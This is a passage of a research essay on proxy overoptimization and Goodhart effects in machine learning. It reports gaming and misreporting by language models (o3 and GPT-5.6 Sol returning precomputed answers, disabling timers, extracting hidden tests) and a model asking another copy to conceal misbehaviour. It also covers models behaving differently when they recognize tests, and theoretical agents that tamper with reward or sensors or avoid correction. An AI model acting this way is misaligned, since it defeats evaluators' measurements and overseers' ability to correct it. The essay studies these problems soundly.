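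Experiments suggest that softer selection helps modestly. Aminian and colleagues generated answers with a small language model and used another language model to judge their true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell when n was large, and softer selection reduced the fall. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions for models that turn images and instructions into actions. The better settings completed tasks safely about 8 to 9 percentage points more often than the model without selection, which did so 43.8% of the time. Very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best for both task completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error.

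Choosing β is therefore the same problem as choosing when to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a method for finding where best-of-n begins to harm the goal, but the theorem behind it does not extend to soft best-of-n. A cautious selection rule also can't improve the candidates it chooses from. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes normally distributed rewards and calculates that any selection rule could gain at most about 2.4 standard deviations of the true reward from 75 candidates.

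### Friction and noise in institutions

Sohl-Dickstein's remedies for institutions include regularization, such as a small charge for every email and court fees that rise with the square of the number of lawsuits an organization files. He argues that a penalty needn't target bad behaviour directly, because in machine learning almost anything that discourages unusual behaviour works well.

The email charge works if most valuable senders send close to the typical volume, which is the same assumption that ridge makes about coefficients. At a tenth of a cent per message, someone who sends 20 emails a day pays 2 cents and a spammer who sends 10 million pays $10,000. But a newsletter with a million willing subscribers pays $1,000 per issue. The squared court fee resembles ridge even more closely, except that a company can avoid it by dividing its lawsuits among subsidiaries, which coefficients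 can't do.

As a way of adding noise, he suggests that selective schools use a form of soft selection, admitting applicants by a weighted lottery with chances proportional to 1/(k + rank), where k is roughly the number of top-tier candidates. Moving from rank 101 to rank 100 would barely change an applicant's chances, so applicants would have less reason to spend months polishing an application. If the ranking is good, however, the lottery makes selection much less accurate. With 1,000 applicants and k = 100, the first name drawn has only a 29% chance of coming from the top 100. If the ranking favours applicants with expensive coaching, the lottery weakens that advantage without removing it.

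His proposal for surprise tests improves the proxy itself instead of limiting how hard anyone optimizes it. Students who don't know the test date can't cram, so their scores should better reflect what they know on an ordinary day. The proposal doesn't fix a test that covers the wrong skills.

Early stopping is the hardest method to transfer outside machine learning. Sohl-Dickstein calls it the most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting, and one of his examples is suspending all trading when share prices become too volatile. A developer can save a model at every stage and return to the best one after the holdout score falls, but an education ministry can't give pupils back the years they spent preparing for tests. It would have to notice the decline quickly or predict it. It could give a small random sample of pupils a broader assessment with no consequences for their schools, and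 ease the pressure on schools to raise test scores when the two results begin to diverge.

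## Whether more data and larger proxy models help

Regularization and early stopping limit how strongly developers optimize a proxy, but developers can also try to improve the proxy itself. A reward model learns from a finite sample of judgements, so part of its error is ordinary overfitting, which shrinks as the sample grows. Larger models trained on more data also tend to predict better. Developers can therefore reasonably hope that, with enough judgements and parameters, a reward model will agree with people so closely that even a strong search finds little to exploit.

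### What scale can remove

The hope is justified for some kinds of error but not for others:

| Source of error | More labels of the same kind | A larger reward model | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Shrinks it | May help or hurt | More labels |
| Limited capacity | No effect | Shrinks it | A larger model |
| Biased labels | No effect | No effect | Different raters or instructions |
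| Missing information | No effect | No effect | Showing raters and the model more |
| Regions without data | Shrink very slowly | Hard to predict | Labels on the outputs that the search finds |

For example, a rater who sees a summary but not the original article can't tell an accurate detail from an invented one. Even with unlimited ratings, the reward model would score the two alike.

### Proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters

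Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies held up better under optimization. The improvement was smooth, and the coefficients of the fitted curves changed by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in size. In reinforcement learning, α could stay fixed for all sizes, and only β, which controls the decline, had to change.

More data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow a clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference, so the models lacked information rather than training steps.

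Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or data. Their results for best-of-1,000 gave weak evidence for this. If true, this would be convenient because validation loss is easy to measure. But all these proxies came from one model family and learned from one gold model, so they may have made similar mistakes on rare outputs. The result might not hold for reward models built in different ways.

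Capacity bounds do not determine whether larger policies overoptimize more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring, though the evidence comes from only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for policies that can.

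These results date from 2022, but their more basic limit is that the gold model both supplied the labels and defined the goal, so the labels could not be biased or lack information. The experiment therefore tested scale mainly on the errors that scale is most likely to fix.

### How quickly rare outputs use up data

A set of M comparisons shows at most 2M outputs. If a kind of output makes up a share q of what the reference policy writes, it will appear about 2Mq times. A policy that writes nothing else, but otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions, is ln(1/q) nats away. The table shows the rarest kind of output that should appear about once, and how much optimization is enough to make a policy produce it every time:

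| Comparisons | Rarest kind expected to appear once | KL divergence needed to produce only that kind (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 7.6 |
| 90,000 | 1 in 180,000 | 12.1 |
| 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 14.5 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 21.4 |

Each thousandfold increase in data adds only 6.9 nats.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, turn similar reasoning into a theorem. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant. If a policy stays within K nats of a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards, then

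average gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

With p = 1, the data limit is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million. They show how to get close to this limit by comparing every pair within a small set of responses and then choosing the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. A thousand comparisons are enough to rank 44 responses. They recommend increasing the KL budget in proportion to ln(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

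The experiment tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score under best-of-n, compared with 99.0% for ln M and only 80.3% for the square root of M. This is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but the results for this proxy can't separate the two logarithmic formulas. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better when the labels had no noise. With noisy labels, it explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, a little below the 97% to 99% reported in the paper's abstract.

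The theorem is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that judging one response reveals nothing about the quality of any other, whereas real reward models generalize. If a model learned a rule that held for every possible output, a finite dataset would be enough to protect it from any search. But if it learned that longer answers are better, and this was true of nearly all its training data, more data from the same source would hardly correct it.

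The theorem also can't explain why the goal falls. The ideal proxy in its proof assigns each response its expected reward given the comparisons. Optimizing this proxy too far stops improving the goal, but on average it doesn't lower the goal. The declines in experiments must come from reward models that fall short of this ideal.

### Labels on the optimized policy's outputs

Developers can get around the slow logarithmic growth by labeling new samples from the optimized policy. If an output appears once in a million samples from the reference policy but in half the samples from the optimized policy, 20 new samples will include about ten examples of it. Finding ten examples in samples from the reference policy would take about 10 million samples.

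*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of answers from the latest policy to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it. After one round, policies more than about 200 nats from the starting point had collapsed to negative gold scores, but after four rounds, scores stayed positive even at such distances. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

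The best method pooled the labels from all rounds, so its advantage could come from fresh labels, from having more labels, or from both. But reward models trained on only the latest round's labels, the same number as in round one, also avoided the collapse, which suggests that the source of the labels matters as well as their number. A comparison with four times as many labels from the original policy would have shown how much each contributes.

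Policy training worked best when each round restarted from the original policy. Continuing from the latest policy worked worst, because a policy that had overoptimized produced less varied outputs and did not recover. Gao and colleagues assumed that each stage would continue from the last when they estimated the benefit of relabelling, so their estimate may be too optimistic about continuing this way.

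### Image classifiers and Go programs under attack

Researchers on adversarial robustness study a harsher version of the same problem. They search directly for a model's mistakes, whereas policy training searches for high scores and may find good outputs in the process. Their results are therefore probably too pessimistic for reward models, but they show how scale affects a model's resistance to a strong search for its mistakes.

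In *adversarial training*, a program searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the altered image with its original label. This relabels images with little effort, since a tiny change should not alter the correct label. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report that the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 44% to 71% in six years. They found that extra computation improved adversarial training less than it improved ordinary training.

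Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the record for accuracy under attack to 74%, using 300 million synthetic training images. Accuracy on unaltered images was already close to 100%. They fitted a formula to models of many sizes and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. People also scored about 90% in a small study, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels. These invalid images therefore account for about 10 of the missing 26 points, and the classifier's own errors account for the other 16. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as their best model used.

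*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds, more encouragingly, that each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. However, this figure averages over random changes, masks and common image corruptions, most of which are made without searching for the particular model's weaknesses. Larger models can be much more reliable on such images and still fail against an attacker who looks for the worst case.

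Go is a useful test because the rules define the goal exactly, so there are no biased labels. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won over 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by leading it to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group, a threat that novices can easily learn to avoid.

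For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 81% | under 5% |
| A different network architecture | Also lost to ring attacks | |

The program trained for nine rounds lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had already met. The new attacker used another version of the ring attack, so the program had not learned the general idea despite seeing many examples. Defence did make attacks harder, and the new attackers won less often when the program searched more positions per move, but the strongest still won 42% to 56% of games at a very high search setting. Relabelling can therefore repair every known failure of a proxy and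 still leave similar failures that later optimization can find.

### Passing tests without doing the task

Programmers often score an AI-written program by running unit tests, which check its output for chosen inputs. These tests are fixed code, so there is no reward model to enlarge or train on more data.

A set of tests is a finite sample of inputs, so a program can overfit by storing the answers. If it has stored the answers to 20 tests, a 21st will expose it. But adding tests doesn't help against a program that changes the meaning of "equal" so that every comparison succeeds, because it will pass the new tests too.

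Language models have used both. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organization METR describes how OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write a fast program, found the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled part of the timing system. METR detected such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks, and in every run of one task from a second collection. The behaviour was over 43 times more common in the second collection, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program there.

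*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this tendency by changing tests to contradict the written instructions, so that any program that passes must violate the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of software problems from SWE-bench with one altered expected answer, and 54% of those with an added contradictory test. It passed only 2.9% of shorter programming puzzles with one altered answer. These tasks have no honest way to pass, so the rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work.

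Changing the conditions reduced cheating more than scale would have. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, though it also lowered performance on the original problems. Letting GPT-5 stop and report a faulty task reduced its cheating rate on the contradictory tests from 54% to 9%. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. METR had found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task. The stricter instructions for GPT-5 also told it to stop and explain any faulty test, which may explain the different results.

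Results from 2026 show no steady trend in cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the earlier Opus 4.6. But METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR was estimating how long a task can be, in human working hours, for the model to have a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither number reliable.

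### Postponing the harm

Defenders of scale can reply that a proxy only has to remain useful for as much optimization as developers apply. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, halving β makes the KL divergence at the peak four times as large. A peak at 8 nats, which takes about 8,000 samples per answer to reach, would move to 32 nats, which would take over 200 trillion. No developer would draw that many, so the decline after the peak would not matter.

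This is a good reply for best-of-n, which needs exponentially more compute as the distance from the initial policy grows. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, which can move much further from the initial policy in an ordinary training run. Wolf and colleagues' policies passed 200 nats in 6,000 training steps with a very light KL penalty. A better proxy also moves the peak further out for reinforcement learning, but developers may respond by training longer. They still need some measure of the goal to know when they have passed the peak.

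The reply doesn't apply to a flawed unit test, because the test stays the same while models get better at finding its flaws. METR suggests using a monitor to detect exploits and then fixing the scoring program instead of punishing the model, since punishment could teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Fixing the scoring program removes the reward for that exploit whether or not the monitor would catch it again.

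## Agents that change the data they are judged on

A photograph in an image benchmark stays the same whichever classifier labels it. Generalization bounds likewise assume that the population would be the same if the developer had trained a different model.

An agent's actions can break this assumption. A self-driving car's steering determines what its cameras see next, so its developers may have tested it in the wrong situations. A lender's credit scores change how applicants behave, so the lender has no fixed population to sample. A language model that can interfere with its own tests can make the scores meaningless. Each of these problems is harder to correct than the one before.

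### Mistakes that compound

In *imitation learning*, a program learns to copy an expert from recordings of what the expert saw and did. Suppose the program picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. An image classifier with the same error rate would make Tε mistakes on average over T independent photographs. But if the program is driving a car and drifts towards the verge, it sees views that are missing from the expert's recordings, and its error rate on those views could be anything.

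Let each step cost between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the learner sees only what the expert would have seen. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the learner's error rate on the expert's situations at that step. In the worst case, it then pays the full cost for all T − t + 1 remaining steps. The error rates ε_t average to ε, so

extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ ε_t = T²ε

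Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some problems the cost really does grow with the square of T. The table shows why, for an error rate of 1 in 1,000:

| Steps | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step | Steps lost if no mistake can be undone | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
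| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

A low average error under one distribution is weak evidence of a low error under another, as with a policy optimized against a fixed reward model. Here, the policy's own mistakes are enough to take it outside the familiar distribution, even if it isn't searching for high scores.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation:

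1. Record the expert and train a policy to copy the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep the policy that does best on validation data.

To see why this helps, let the learner drive for a while and then hand control to the expert. Handing over one step later changes only one action. If that action is wrong, suppose it adds at most u to the total cost, given that the expert drives from then on. Moving the handover through all T steps gives

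extra cost ≤ u × T × ε′

where ε′ is the learner's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

ε′ can also be larger than ε, because a simple policy may copy an expert well on an ordinary road and badly when the vehicle is at an odd angle to it. DAgger guarantees that, after enough rounds, one of its policies has an ε′ close to the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. If no available policy does well on those situations, ε′ can still be large.

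Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. When the program learned only from a human's laps, more laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program that only copied the expert often got stuck against one. Programs trained with DAgger learned to get free because they had also got stuck during training.

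The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program used its guess about each letter to help read the next, but most of its input was the image, which its guesses could not affect.

### Predictions that change the outcome

DAgger assumes that the road stays the same while the learner improves, but people often respond to predictions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

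Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model. The *performative risk* of θ is the model's average loss on D(θ). A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model with parameters θ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ). Retraining a stable model on data from D(θ) therefore returns the same model.

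An adaptation of one of their examples shows the difference. A lender has equal numbers of risky borrowers (x = 1) and safe borrowers (x = −1), and predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θx. The interest rates it sets in response make the true probability

1/2 + (0.2 + 0.25θ)x

The lender scores its predictions by squared error:

| Model | θ | Predicted default rate, risky group | Actual default rate, risky group | Performative risk |
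|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data from before it set any rates | 0.20 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.27 | 77% | 77% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Each retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.25θ, which gives 0.20, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on. The distance from the stable value shrinks by a factor of four each time.

The optimal model is wrong about the default rate by 10 points, yet it has the lowest loss because exaggerating the differences between borrowers makes their behaviour more predictable. It pushes more of the risky borrowers into default and more of the safe ones into repaying. Performative risk correctly accounts for the effect of the predictions, but it is still a proxy, and a lender should probably not want to minimize it here.

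The general condition for retraining to converge uses three numbers. The slope of the loss changes at a rate of at least γ as θ changes, and at most β as either θ or the data change. The sensitivity s limits how far the data distribution can shift for each unit of change in θ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

s < γ/β

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a navigation app predicts whether a road will be jammed, and drivers believe it. A forecast of a jam keeps the road clear, and a forecast of a clear road causes a jam. An app that retrains on the latest day's traffic will alternate between the two forecasts and be wrong every day.

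Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when s is small, if the loss is strongly convex and does not change too quickly with the data. The two can be far apart when people respond strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore gives conditions under which a developer can minimize performative risk directly instead of retraining until the model stops changing.

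*Take Goodhart Seriously* treats performativity as another source of error, because the objective shifts while the developer is optimizing it. The paper predicts that this effect will grow as AI systems become more influential, but leaves it out of the main argument because the research is too preliminary.

### Strategic classification

Applicants sometimes change their data to get a better decision. Researchers call this *strategic classification*, and Perdomo and colleagues show that it is a special case of performative prediction. The institution publishes a rule, and each applicant then picks the features that give the greatest benefit after subtracting the money and effort needed to change them.

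Suppose a lender's applicants are spread evenly over whole-number credit scores from 1 to 100, and those with a true score of at least 60 will repay. An applicant can raise the reported score by up to 10 points, at some expense, without becoming any more likely to repay. If the lender approves everyone who reports 60 or more, applicants with true scores of 50 to 59 all report 60. They outnumber the honest 60s by ten to one, so the retrained rule requires 61. The next applicants adjust to that, and the threshold keeps rising:

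| Threshold | True scores of those who report exactly the threshold | Bad loans, as a share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 to 60 | 10% |
| 65 | 55 to 65 | 5% |
| 70 | 60 to 70 | 0% |

Retraining stops at 65, where good borrowers outnumber bad ones among the people who report exactly 65. A threshold of 70 would make no mistakes, but the lender can't discover this from its own records. They don't show that good borrowers would respond by reporting 70, so 70 looks worse than 65 because it appears to turn away more good borrowers than bad ones.

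*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes more generally that the data a stable model produces cannot show that the model is suboptimal. Even a large, carefully protected holdout has this limitation, because the lender draws it from people who are responding to the current rule. To find the better threshold, the lender would have to try it or predict how applicants would respond to it.

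The threshold of 70 also harms good borrowers with true scores of 60 to 69, who must now pay to inflate their scores to get the loans they deserve. The error rate does not measure this harm. The example assumes that changing a score never changes the outcome, but a student who studies harder for a test may learn something, and then responding to the proxy helps the goal.

### Tampering with the measurement

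The lender still sees correctly who repays, but an agent that can affect how its performance is measured may remove even that check. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse this problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* using *causal influence diagrams*, which use arrows to show what can affect what. An agent can have a reward-based reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward.

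Their running example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Three paths lead to a higher reward:

| Path | What the agent does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Action → state of the world → reward | Pushes diamonds into the goal area |
| Action → reward function → reward | Steps on a tile that makes rocks count as valuable |
| Action → sensor → observation → reward | Covers its camera with fake pictures of diamonds |

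Only the first path involves doing the task. The diagrams can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that one exists, since an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

In one version of the grid, the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks, but a user will correct it if the agent walks past. Everitt and colleagues compare several designs for the agent, including these:

| How the agent evaluates a plan | What it does |
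|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both |
| By its current reward function, allowing for later changes to its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, as if its behaviour would never change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

The second agent gains nothing from a more generous reward function, because it evaluates the future with its current one. But it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that function, since a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. The third agent ignores this effect, so it neither resists the correction nor seeks it.

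The third design works however capable the agent is, but only if the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and rewards depend only on the state of the world. It also doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with sensors. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world, which requires a reward function that can interpret those beliefs correctly. They leave open how to specify a good reward, and say that researchers still need to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them.

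### Cheating and test recognition

Language models already interfere with their evaluations in ways that make the results hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

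| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

More tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which row to use. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been informative.

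METR found the cheating partly reassuring. The model misbehaved openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore thinks more dangerous tendencies would probably also have come to light. But it warns that a future model with a cleaner record could be more worrying, because training may have taught it to avoid detection.

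A model can also distort an evaluation's results without altering the evaluation, by recognizing that it is being tested and behaving differently. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not report how often the model recognized a test.

How often a model recognizes tests can greatly affect its measured rate of rule-breaking. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1%. Running 10,000 tests would make this wrong estimate look precise, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If the next version recognizes 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1%, and developers could mistake better test recognition for a tenfold improvement in behaviour.

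The organization under evaluation can affect the published result too. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post under a non-disclosure agreement. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When acting corrects errors

Acting can also make errors disappear faster than they would in a fixed dataset. Consider a *bandit* learner, which repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. An *optimistic* learner picks the option with the highest plausible average reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, a common way to calculate this for an option it has tried n times, in a run of T rounds, is

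average reward so far + √(2 ln T / n)

The bandit learner tends to choose options that it overrates, just as best-of-n sampling tends to keep outputs that a reward model overrates. But the learner then receives the true reward and corrects its estimate. Selecting on error does harm when the proxy is fixed, but here it leads the learner to test the estimates that most need checking. If an option is worse than the best one by Δ, the learner will almost certainly abandon it within about 8 ln T / Δ² tries, where T is the number of rounds. For Δ = 0.2 and a million rounds, that is about 2,800 tries, or 0.3% of the total.

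Learning theory can also drop the assumption that data are independent of the learner. As *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) notes, *online learning* gives strong guarantees even when an adversary chooses the data. These guarantees limit *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight. For ten actions with losses between 0 and 1, EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, has an average regret of at most 0.013 per round after a million rounds, whatever losses the adversary chooses. Ross and colleagues use such a guarantee to analyse DAgger, whose data change each time the policy does.

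Developers can look for a policy's errors. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes and reaching it is worth 1. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may stop at that policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of later mazes, the mouse can lose 0.9 on average.

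Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary choose the training mazes in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result. The adversary would pick mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the mouse would have to learn to look for the cheese instead of heading for the corner. They prove that if training brings the worst-case shortfall close to its lowest possible value, it prevents this failure in every mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, current methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes failed.

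All these methods need feedback on the goal. The mouse must receive a reliable reward for cheese in the rare mazes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. A bandit learner that gets feedback only on a proxy will find the option with the best proxy score. If the makers of the spam filter update it every day with labels from the same annotators, it will keep blocking newsletters.

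### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The usual definition of regret also has a flaw when the environment reacts to what the learner does. It compares the learner's action in each round with the alternatives in that round, given the learner's earlier actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that a learner could achieve low regret by making the alternatives perform badly. If one action always causes every option to fail in the next round, a learner that repeats it will suffer heavy losses but have almost no regret.

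They propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner's total loss with what it would have lost by playing the best fixed action from the start, taking into account how the environment would have reacted. No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adversary. To prove this, they pick an action that the learner has some probability p > 0 of playing in the first round. The adversary imposes no loss in that round. If the learner played that action, the adversary imposes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise, it never imposes a loss. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always playing a different action would have led to no loss. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

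With two actions, p is at least 1/2 for one of them, so for any learner there is an adversary that can make it lose at least half of the later rounds on average. This is a worst case, and a learner would lose less in many environments. But the learner can't protect itself by exploring carefully, because its first exploratory step may be the mistake that causes the later losses.

Arora and colleagues show that learning becomes possible again if the adversary remembers only the last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a batch of more than m rounds, so that the effects of earlier choices wear off, and judges the action by its average loss over the batch. This makes learning much slower. With ten actions and a memory of ten rounds, their bound on EXP3's average policy regret is 0.22 per round after a million rounds, even with the best batch length, and it takes a billion rounds to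 fall to 0.022.
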